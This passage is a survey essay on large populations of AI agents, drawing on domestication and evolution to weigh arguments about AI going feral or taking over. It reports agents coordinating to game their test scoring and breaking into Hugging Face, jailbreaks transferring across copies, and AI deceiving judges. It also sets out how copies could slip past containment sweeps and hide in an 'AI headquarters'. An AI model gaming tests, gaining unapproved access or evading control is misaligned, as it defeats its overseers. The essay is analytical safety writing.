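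METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. It reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

One agent set up the message board, at first to ask for help with a task that a fault in the test had made impossible. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found the board. Many of them also had impossible tasks, so they shared the aim of tricking the automatic scoring system into giving them a pass. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

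The agents soon began to divide up the work. One agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and started assigning tasks to others. It sent hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing a plan or telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own test to get information for the group. METR concludes that together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

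This is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can coordinate without anyone telling them to. It is weaker evidence about how efficient they were, since nobody ran the same test with 12 agents or 120 for comparison. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never joined the board. METR's investigators also had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

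The incident also shows a correlated error on a large scale. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers their tests required. They didn't submit them because they assumed the scoring system would also check how they had got them. They had picked up this assumption from a research paper about the test, and it spread to newcomers through the message board. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round an obstacle that didn't exist. If a thousand agents had worked separately, at least one might have tried submitting the answer.

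### Shared goals

Cooperation is difficult for people and most animals partly because individuals want different things. Workers in an ant colony are usually sisters, and most of them can pass on their genes only by helping the queen breed, which removes much of the conflict. Copies of an AI model are more alike than sisters. They don't compete for mates or pay, and each could in principle predict how another would respond to the same situation. A large group of copies with the same aim might therefore avoid much of the contracting, supervision and office politics found in human organisations.

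However, copies with identical weights can have different aims. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate a price, the two copies work against each other. Copies can also be rivals because they are alike, as when each wants to win the same prize for itself. In the Hugging Face incident, each agent had its own test to pass, but one trick could have let them all pass, so an agent gave up little by helping the others. Some agents went further and risked their own results, and it isn't clear why. The agents weren't all copies of one model either, so agents evidently don't need identical weights to cooperate.

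### Shared weaknesses

Uniformity can leave even a very large population vulnerable to a single threat. In the 1950s and 1960s, American seed companies adopted a type of maize that produced no pollen, so they could breed hybrids without removing the tassels of millions of plants by hand. By 1970 most of the maize in the United States carried this trait, which also made the plants unusually sensitive to a toxin from one strain of a common fungus. The fungus had been a minor nuisance, but that year this strain destroyed more than 15% of the country's crop.

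Suppose there are a thousand copies of an AI model, and a new threat has a 1% chance of defeating any given copy. The average loss is ten copies whether they are identical or varied, but the range of likely outcomes is different. If the copies all differ in the relevant way, about ten will fail, and the chance of losing all of them is practically zero. If they are identical, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that they all do.

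A wording that gets one copy to ignore its safety training will usually work on the others too. An attacker can also keep trying. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* found that the formula for repeated attempts applies to harmful requests as well as mathematics problems, so the chance that a model refuses every time falls exponentially with the number of tries. More attempts help the attacker in a way that Lanchester's laws don't describe, because a single success may be enough.

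Developers also use AI models to check the work of other models, but shared weaknesses make this less safe, and identical copies would all miss the same fault. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the work of others, and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake.

Shared weaknesses could also help people, since a flaw that stops one copy of a dangerous system might stop them all. But people would have to find the flaw before they needed it, and the system's own copies might find it first. Developers can also repair a uniform system much faster than farmers can replace a crop. Maize growers had to wait for new seed, but once someone has noticed a fault and trained a version without it, engineers can replace the weights on every machine they run within hours.

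## Domesticated animals, and who controls the copying of AI

Engineers can repair or withdraw an AI model only while they decide which copies run. Farmers have the same kind of power over livestock. Chickens outnumber people about three to one, and the world's cattle together weigh about as much as all of humanity, yet neither controls anything, because people decide which animals breed, where they live and when they die.

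### The broiler chicken

The chicken descends from the red jungle fowl, a forest bird of South and South-East Asia. In 2022 Joris Peters and colleagues dated the earliest clearly domestic chicken bones, from what is now Thailand, to around 3,500 years ago. For most of the time since then, chickens stayed small. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) analysed the widths of 486 leg bones from 74 sites in London. Chickens there were about the size of jungle fowl from Roman times until 1340. They grew larger over the next three centuries and then stayed much the same size until 1900.

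Broilers, the chickens farmers raise for meat, are much newer. In *Broiler genetics and the future outlook*, Siegel (2023) writes that chicken meat was a by-product of the egg industry until about a century ago. In the 1940s, American breeders began competing to produce a meatier bird in a contest called Chicken of Tomorrow. A broiler from a 1957 breed weighed a fifth to a quarter as much as a modern one.

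A broiler chicken today hatches in an incubator, grows up in a heated shed with as many as 50,000 others, and is slaughtered at five to seven weeks. Hens don't start laying until they are several months old, so almost no broiler lives long enough to breed. Breeding companies keep separate flocks for that, and three of them supply 90% of the world's broiler chicks. The number of broilers alive therefore depends on how much chicken people want to eat. If everyone stopped eating it, farmers would stop hatching chicks, and nearly all the broilers would be gone within two months.

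Breeding broiler chickens for fast-growing muscle has also left them with hearts and lungs that are small for their bodies, and many go lame. In one study that Bennett and colleagues cite, postponing slaughter from five weeks to nine made the death rate seven times as high. They conclude that the modern broiler can't live without intensive human care.

### Cattle and the aurochs

Cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox whose bulls could stand 1.8 metres at the shoulder. People domesticated it in the Near East about 10,500 years ago, and separately in South Asia. In 2012 Ruth Bollongino and colleagues estimated from ancient DNA that the Near Eastern herds began with about 80 females. The aurochs has since gone extinct, but there are now more than a billion cattle.

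People hunted the aurochs and turned the land it grazed into fields and pasture, much of it for cattle. By the 16th century one of the last herds lived in the forest of Jaktorów in Poland, under the king's protection. Royal inspectors counted 38 animals in 1564, and the last one, a female, died in 1627. The aurochs was better than cattle at feeding and defending itself, but cattle multiplied because they were more useful to people.

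Farmers can now use artificial insemination to spread one animal's genes widely. A Holstein bull called Toystory fathered an estimated 500,000 calves this way before he died in 2014. But a population that depends on its usefulness to people can also collapse. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, because people bred fewer of them after buying cars, trucks and tractors.

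### Who controls reproduction

Domestication has no sharp boundary, but Boudry and Friederich use the most common test, whether people control an animal's reproduction. By that test, cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

Controlling reproduction lets people change animals' behaviour as well as their bodies. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, letting only the tamest in each generation have cubs. Within about ten generations, some of the foxes wagged their tails and whined for attention. His team later bred another line from the foxes most hostile to people, and those became more aggressive, so breeding makes animals docile only if the breeders select for docility. Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears or patchy coats, which nobody had selected for, though the original farm foxes may already have carried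 some of these traits.

Feral animals descend from domesticated ones but breed without human control. Around 6 million feral pigs, many of them part wild boar, live in about 35 American states and cause billions of dollars of damage a year. By common estimates, hunters and trappers have to remove around two-thirds of a population every year to stop it growing. People have lost control of the pigs' numbers without the pigs gaining any control over people.

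How easily an animal can go feral depends on what breeders have done to it. Escaped chickens thrive on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, where they have mixed with the descendants of jungle fowl that Polynesian settlers brought, but a flock of modern broilers would soon die there.

### Did wheat domesticate people?

Several popular writers have argued that domestication also benefited the domesticated species. In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992), Stephen Budiansky described it as a strategy on the animals' part, because those that lived near people left more offspring. Michael Pollan made a similar case in *The Botany of Desire* (2001) for apples, tulips, cannabis and potatoes, which spread by giving people things they wanted. Yuval Noah Harari went furthest, claiming in *Sapiens* that wheat domesticated humans. Wheat began as a wild grass in the Middle East and came to cover more than two million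 square kilometres, while people gave up varied diets and spent their days clearing, weeding and watering fields for it.

Wheat has done well by abundance and biomass, but it does not control people. Domesticated wheat holds its ripe seeds on the stalk instead of scattering them as wild wheat does, so few would grow unless someone threshed and sowed them. People also decide which wheat to plant. From the 1960s, farmers on much of the world's wheat land replaced tall varieties with short ones that Norman Borlaug and other breeders had developed.

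Harari's argument about dependence is stronger. Once farming had allowed populations to grow, people couldn't all go back to hunting and gathering, even though many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than their ancestors. But dependence gives control only to a party that can exploit it, for instance by threatening to stop supplying something, and wheat can't do that. Budiansky's argument works better as an account of how some partnerships began. The first dogs may have been wolves that scavenged around camps long before anyone bred them selectively.

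### Will competition make AI selfish?

In an interview with Time (2023), Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would become smarter than people and take over, and added, "if you want to know what that feels like, ask a chicken."

Chickens are numerous, but humans control their lives. The comparison suggests that people could also survive under AI, even in their billions, without any power over their own lives. But unlike chickens, which had no part in making humans, people build AI systems and choose which ones to keep. Researchers disagree about whether those choices will keep AI docile.

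Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they probably won't. He relied on three conditions for evolution that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out in 1970:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some of the differences affect how many descendants they leave.
3. Descendants resemble their parents.

AI development can meet all three. Companies build many models, some attract more users and money than others, and developers base new models on successful old ones. Hendrycks expects this competition to favour AI that looks after itself. For example, if an AI agent looks more productive because it hides its mistakes and collects more computing power than it needs, its owner will run more copies of it, and rival companies will imitate it. Animals often help relatives, or others that can return the favour, but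 Hendrycks doubts that either kind of cooperation would protect people from an AI much more capable than they are.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding meets them too. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, so docile dogs leave more descendants. Selfishness usually evolves when selection is blind, meaning nobody is choosing. They accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection so broadly that it includes breeding, then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

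Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development doesn't much resemble blind evolution. Engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from other companies' models, so there is no clear line of descent along which small advantages could build up. People decided to build GPT-5; it didn't arise from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing for survival. Developers also try to weed out models that deceive or disobey. But Boudry and Friederich don't think domesticated AI is necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

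A capable AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich answer that the AI would already need a selfish aim to do this, so the pretence can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't rule out deception. Even without natural selection, training could accidentally give a model an unwanted aim, which the model could then hide. Some researchers also argue that almost any aim gives an AI a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Boudry and Friederich don't discuss this argument, known as instrumental convergence, in their paper.

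*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them and goes further, arguing that people need not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate them. Developers select AI for usefulness, so the more likely danger is a submissive AI that flatters its users and confirms their unrealistic beliefs. But most developers didn't intend the flattery either. It resulted from rewarding answers that people liked, much as lameness in chickens resulted from breeding them to grow fast.

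### Breeding for intelligence

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raised a different objection in April 2026. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which AI systems reproduce in an open environment and people lose control. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral animals.

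They cite decades of experiments with digital organisms to show what can happen in an ecosystem. In one of the best known, Tierra, the biologist Thomas Ray put a short self-copying program into a simulated computer around 1990. The copying sometimes introduced errors, and the programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved that were little more than half as long as the original program and reproduced by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Nobody had designed the parasites, and they had no intelligence.

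Müller and colleagues think even the breeder scenario is risky. Farmers bred sheep for wool and cows for milk, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape their control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's news release about the paper, thousands of years of breeding made livestock easier to control, but breeding AI for intelligence could make it harder to control.

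They also warn that imperfect attempts to contain an evolving AI will select for versions that evade containment, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running, and 100 of them have a modification that hides them from the defenders' software. Each sweep shuts down 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. The survivors then multiply back to a million, and the hidden copies' descendants inherit the modification.

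| Sweep | Hidden copies before the sweep | All copies left after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 10,100 |
| 2 | about 9,900 | about 19,800 |
| 3 | about 500,000 | about 505,000 |
| 4 | about 990,000 | about 990,000 |

The first sweep appears to succeed, but by the fourth the method is useless. Defenders could do better by repeating the sweep before the survivors multiply, or by using two unrelated methods at once, as doctors do with drugs. The example also assumes that the copies differ in ways their descendants inherit. Copying a file alone doesn't produce such differences, so something would have to modify the copies' weights, instructions or stored notes.

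Müller and colleagues conclude that people must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI. It is already too late to do this for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can copy and modify them and their developers can't recall them.

### Chess programs and computer viruses

Boudry agrees that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close it is. He replied to their paper in July 2026 with a short commentary in the same journal. It condensed the argument of a longer essay on his own site, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and he also set out his views in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

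Boudry denies that greater intelligence brings a desire to escape. Developers have improved chess programs for decades, and programs that easily beat the best human players are no harder to control than earlier ones. This does show that a program can become more capable without becoming more ambitious. But a chess program only chooses moves, and getting better at chess teaches it nothing about computer security or people. AI companies now train general agents to write software, use networks and work for hours without supervision, and these skills are much more useful for evading control.

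OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems less than two weeks after the commentary appeared. By Boudry's definition, the agents were domesticated, because people at OpenAI had chosen which models to train and run. The break-in shows that agents can become harder to contain as they become more capable, even while people decide which models to build. It is not evidence that selection had made the agents selfish, since METR describes them as mainly trying to learn how a test scored them.

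Müller and colleagues also argued that with open weights, no single breeder is in charge. Boudry replies that domestication has always worked this way. Countless farmers and dog owners made their own choices, which is partly why dogs vary so much. If some users breed AI to be addictive or to attack computers, he argues, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but the distinction matters less to the victims. Breeders who all want more clicks can make AI worse for everyone else even if every copy stays under human control.

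Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases it. He thinks it would be hard to eradicate but not catastrophic, and compares it to computer viruses. Programmers have written viruses for decades, including some that alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up before the damage became catastrophic. A reader replied to his essay that feral animals keep much of what people bred into them. Feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than bite them, so AI descended from docile models might stay fairly docile for a time.

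Computer viruses are a weaker precedent than they seem. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that most copy themselves without variation, so they can't evolve, and that new versions mostly come from human programmers. The history of viruses shows that defenders can keep pace with human attackers, but not that they could keep pace with a program that improves itself. Even viruses that don't evolve are hard to eliminate. Conficker, which began spreading in 2008, still infected hundreds of thousands of computers more than a decade later, although Microsoft had released a fix before it appeared.

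Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. That is true of parasites and hosts that have lived together for a long time, but a parasite can do much more harm to a new host. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked the probable extinction of 90 amphibian species to a fungus that people had spread around the world. Boudry mentions humans as a different kind of exception, because they wiped out many large animals. But he expects feral AI to face opposition from domesticated AI as well as from people.

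### The reply, and Boudry's answer

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that people should act against a threat of serious or irreversible harm before the science is certain. They also repeat that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Developers can't fully understand a complex model from its weights, so they must judge it by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but disastrous failures.

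Cattle breeders have made a mistake of this kind. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a bull born in 1962, had daughters that gave so much milk that breeders used him and his sons heavily. Nobody knew that he carried a mutation fatal to embryos that inherit it from both parents, so the breeders spread it around the world even though they controlled reproduction almost completely. Geneticists identified the mutation decades later and estimated that it had caused about 525,000 lost pregnancies, at a cost of about $420 million.

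Boudry responds to the reply in *What Does AI Want?*. He accepts the point about judging AI by its behaviour, but notes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years before they knew anything about genes. That's true, but an AI model that recognises a test might behave differently during it, which Chief couldn't have done on the days when someone measured the milk.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as deception. Müller and colleagues argue that a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire more abilities, including reproduction. Boudry thinks today's models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing and gain nothing when a lie works. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know what it is doing either, but its genes spread if the trick succeeds. This reasonably explains why an AI's lie differs from an animal's, but the difference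 matters less for safety, as Boudry partly concedes, because an imitated lie can mislead people just as well as a real one.

Boudry objects to the precautionary principle because it leaves out the harm caused by avoiding a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. But like Müller and colleagues, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so they are closer on policy than the argument suggests.

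### Evolution in a simulated market

Most of this dispute rests on comparisons with biology, but in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what selection does to a population of AI agents. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the written instructions a model receives before it starts work.

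Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but it paid one unit for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers chose one of the five most profitable survivors, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent. A third group had no money, and two agents chosen at random lost their places each round. The researchers ran each version ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

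| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| Random removal | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

The payments explain why selection was so strong. In the market with fines, an agent that was right 37% of the time lost an average of 215 units a round and would go bankrupt in about five rounds. Agents there needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent could write at most 100 per answer and still break even, and the easiest way to save tokens was to skip the working. Successful prompts there included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

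Accuracy collapsed under token charges because agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The agents couldn't have planned this, since they didn't know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory. The random-removal result suggests that rewriting the prompts tended to make agents write more and answer more accurately even without selection, although the change could have been chance. If it wasn't, rewriting may explain some of the rise in accuracy under fines, while the fall under token charges happened despite it.

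The experiment supports part of Hendrycks's argument, because competition alone changed how the agents behaved, and one of the changes harmed customers. It did not produce agents that sought power or protected themselves. The researchers also controlled reproduction throughout, so this was closer to careless breeding than to animals going feral. In a real market, customers would quickly abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they might not notice a similar decline in work that is hard to check, such as legal research or medical advice.

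### When AI systems design their successors

AI systems increasingly help to design new AI systems, and this could produce an evolutionary process unlike anything in biology. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models it as a tree in which each program designs programs that may look nothing like itself. Let yₘ be the number of copies of program m, and fₘ its fitness, meaning how much computing power people give its descendants. Let Qₙₘ be the chance that program m designs program n. The next generation then contains

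yₙ(next) = Σ Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ

copies of program n, where Σ means adding up the results for every program m. People control f, but the programs themselves determine Q.

In biology, a theorem by Ronald Fisher shows that average fitness can't fall if there is no mutation and each type's fitness stays fixed. It rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half the population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 2, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average rises by about 0.17. But AI systems that redesign their successors make very large changes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In Harris's model, average fitness could fall towards zero if each program designed a worse one.

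Harris proves that fitness will reach the highest attainable level under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. A program's long-run success then depends on how well its descendants do, so a program that performs poorly itself can still succeed through good successors.

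This is a problem if people can't measure what they want. Suppose they give each AI computing power in proportion to a score, which is its real ability plus whatever it gains by deceiving its judges. An honest system with an ability of 10 scores 10, while a system with an ability of 8 that gains 4 through deception scores 12. If each only makes copies of itself, the deceptive system's numbers grow 1.2 times as fast, and after 25 generations it outnumbers the honest one by about 95 to one. A system that combined great ability with deception would do better still, and Harris shows that this kind of selection favours both.

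Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling judges, but objective measures can go wrong too. In the simulated market, charging agents for the number of tokens they wrote, which is an objective measure, ruined their arithmetic. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and assumes that they don't change how they design successors in response to what people do. Both omissions could matter a great deal if the systems were trying to evade control.

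### Copying without permission

AI can go feral only if it can make and run copies without human approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for some of the skills this requires. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the improvement is only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It also had no evidence that models were trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

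AISI's figures cover models only up to the third quarter of 2025. Newer models are considerably more capable, so AISI's judgement about real conditions may already be out of date. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite two papers, one from 2025 and one from 2026, as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves without permission. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

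Copying is only one of the things evolution needs. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking whether an AI system can start new copies by itself, whether changes persist from one copy to the next, whether something produces variation, whether some variants do better than others, and whether the system has access to outside tools and networks. They also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, as breeders keep pedigrees, and to forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own. Such records would help only with systems whose owners follow the rules.

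A feral pig can feed itself in any suitable forest, but a copy of an AI model needs hardware that somebody owns and electricity that somebody pays for. The largest models need several specialised chips, so a large population of unauthorised copies would have to rent, steal or hide a lot of expensive equipment. Owners could switch off any machine where they found a copy. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers would be much harder to find, and as they improve, a copy running on a home computer could do more.

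## Whether ability and numbers together would let AI dominate humans

A few hidden copies on home computers would not threaten anyone's control of the world. For AI to decide whether, where and in what numbers people live, several other things would also have to be true. The full argument runs like this:

1. AI systems will match or exceed people at the tasks by which people gain and keep control, such as planning, research, persuasion and fighting.
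2. Copies of these systems will become very numerous.
3. The copies will be able to act together.
4. They will be able to secure the chips, electricity and buildings they need, so that people can't simply switch them off.
5. They will have a reason to act against human interests.
6. So AI systems could take control from people.

If the claim about motive were false, AI systems might still be able to take control, but there would be no reason to expect them to try.

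An argument with this many steps can sound convincing even when there is room for doubt at each one. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all five are true at about 33%. That figure would understate the risk if AI could take control even if some of the premises were false, and the best-known versions of the argument do leave some out.

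### Three versions of the argument

Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) relies on ability. He imagines a system far more intelligent than any person. As Holden Karnofsky summarises it on Cold Takes, such a system could design better AI, break into computers worldwide, manipulate people, make a fortune and invent cheap weapons that could overpower armies. It would also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop. One such system might be enough, so the argument doesn't require many copies or cooperation among them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also start from superior ability. They expect AI to substantially outperform human experts at every kind of mental work, and think the current path has a high chance of ending in catastrophe, through misuse or war as well as loss of control.

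Karnofsky's version of the argument relies on numbers and resources. He assumes that each copy is only about as capable as a person, and compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He starts with several hundred million copies, which would be more than 100 times as many as the US armed forces have members, but only 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. His argument therefore also depends on the copies paying for further growth, which a shortage of chips could slow.

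In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute combined the concerns about ability and numbers, asking whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*). The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the reasoning more fully in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), though he doubts parts of it. On this reasoning, AI systems could become better than people at many tasks, and could outnumber them because they are built into phones, cars and computers. By then, people may also have put AI in charge of much of the economy and many weapons.

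Being given power is an advantage separate from ability or numbers. The Praetorian Guard was a tiny part of the Roman population and no cleverer than the rest, but its members were able to kill several emperors because the emperors had armed them and kept them close.

| What has to be true | Bostrom | Karnofsky | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of each copy | Far above human | About human | Above human in the tasks that matter |
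| Number of copies | One could be enough | Comparable to the human population | Large, but possibly well below the human population |
| Copies act together | Not needed if there is only one | Needed | Needed |
| Hardware is safe from shutdown | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Reason to act against people | Needed | Assumed for the sake of argument | Needed |

With advantages in both ability and numbers, AI would need less of each. If ability and numbers multiplied, as they do under Lanchester's linear law, 800 million copies would match 8 billion people if each copy were ten times as able as a person. Under Lanchester's square law, each copy would have to be a hundred times as able. Neither law describes a contest fought partly with money and software, but these calculations illustrate how greater ability could make up for having fewer copies than there are people.

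### Would AI systems work together?

Many companies and governments will have advanced AI and will want different things from it. If one group of copies tried to seize power, people could use other systems to stop it. Bales points out that AI less sophisticated than the attackers would still help humans close the gap with them, and that people might form alliances with some systems against others. An AI system that attacked would therefore take a large risk.

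Karnofsky replies that a balance of power would not help if AI systems collectively had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate. Only the total number and resources of the AI systems relative to those of humans would then matter. That is true, but it assumes that AI systems would coordinate, which the objection denies. Two systems can have goals that conflict with each other as well as with humans' goals. If each wants all the world's chips for its own project, then to cooperate they would have to divide the chips and trust each other to keep the bargain.

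Copies of one model are more likely to share aims, so a hundred million copies of the same model would be more worrying than a hundred million split among fifty unrelated models. Different models can also cooperate when their interests coincide, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Bales thinks much depends on whether AI systems have better ways to make deals with each other than with people. They would have an advantage if they could read each other's intentions from their weights, but nobody can do that reliably yet.

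Rivalry between powerful groups doesn't always protect weaker ones. Whaling nations competed with each other, which gave each a reason to kill whales before the others could. In 1521 Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital with about a thousand Spaniards because tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought on his side and smallpox had already ravaged the city. Spain later ruled most of those allies too. People who joined one AI system against another could also lose control, even if their side won.

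### Could people switch off the hardware?

AI systems run on machines that people own, power and repair. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but expects hostile copies to wait. They would mostly behave well while people gave them more work and ran more of them, much as rebels hold off until they have a real chance of winning. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

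The copies would also need somewhere to run that people couldn't shut down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or run on a company's computers while making it look as if the machines were doing their normal work. If they already operated military drones, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government. Once the copies had enough weapons or human allies, other governments might hesitate to attack them, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

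Parts of Karnofsky's scenario are easy to believe, since criminals already rent servers under false names. But he also suggests that a huge population of copies could fit in a fairly small space, possibly underground, which looks doubtful with current hardware. At today's rates of electricity use, 100 million copies would need roughly 1 to 40 gigawatts, and even the low figure is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A million copies might need as little as 11 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide among the world's data centres.

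AI systems also depend on people for new hardware. Chips wear out, and replacing them takes mines, power stations, factories and thousands of specialised suppliers. An AI system that killed the people who do this work would eventually run out of working machines, unless robots could do the work instead. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would wipe out humanity soon after becoming able to.

AI's dependence on humans is a weaker reason to think that humans would stay in control. Slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved and still had power over them. Being able to cut off electricity protects people only if they are willing to do it. If hospitals, banks and food deliveries all relied on the same AI systems, switching them off could kill many people, and a government that wasn't sure an attack was under way might wait too long.

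### Why ability is not the same as power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison between species underlying Bostrom's version. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that species can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that power matters rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and deny that it is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who are using AI.

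Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, which could give it more power, and that enough power could lead to a loss of human control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that people can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power by giving each system access only to what it needs for its task, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do much of this without being forced to, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

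Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability doesn't automatically bring power, since even a brilliant person can be kept in prison. But OpenAI's agents found flaws in the barriers around them and gained access that nobody had given them, so ability can help a system acquire power as well as use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although weapons are among the most dangerous things to put under AI control. People with AI tools can keep up with hostile AI only if the tools keep working for them. If those tools helped the attackers instead, people would be left with their unaided abilities.

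The essay also makes the testable prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI turned out to be much better at such persuasion, cut-offs and access rules would offer less protection, because it could persuade the people in charge of them.

Much of the essay's case for gradual economic change rests on how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Slow adoption doesn't protect people from attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They have human attackers in mind, but the same is true of a hostile AI system. They propose strengthening likely targets, such as hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic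 DNA, which would also help against AI attackers.

The journalist Derek Thompson greatly admires the original essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. Many technologists expect AI that writes its own code to start a cycle in which each model builds a better one, which could increase ability very quickly. The improved models would still need access to money, machines or weapons to have much power, but people would have less time to decide what access to allow.

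### Power over people and power to act

Bales distinguishes two meanings of power that tend to be conflated in the argument for takeover. Power over people is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power to act is the ability to do many different things, and money and technology increase it. When one group has illegitimate power over another, the second group is always worse off in this respect, but everyone's power to act can grow at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while her patients become healthy.

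The usual argument is that AI will seek the power to act, because money and computing power help with almost any goal. This doesn't mean that people will lose power, but Bales describes two ways in which they might.

An AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This makes sense only if the system is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough that they could still be useful to it or get in its way. Bales calls this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists. If AI improves gradually, it may have to pass through the zone, but any system that could overpower humanity might already have no use for human workers.

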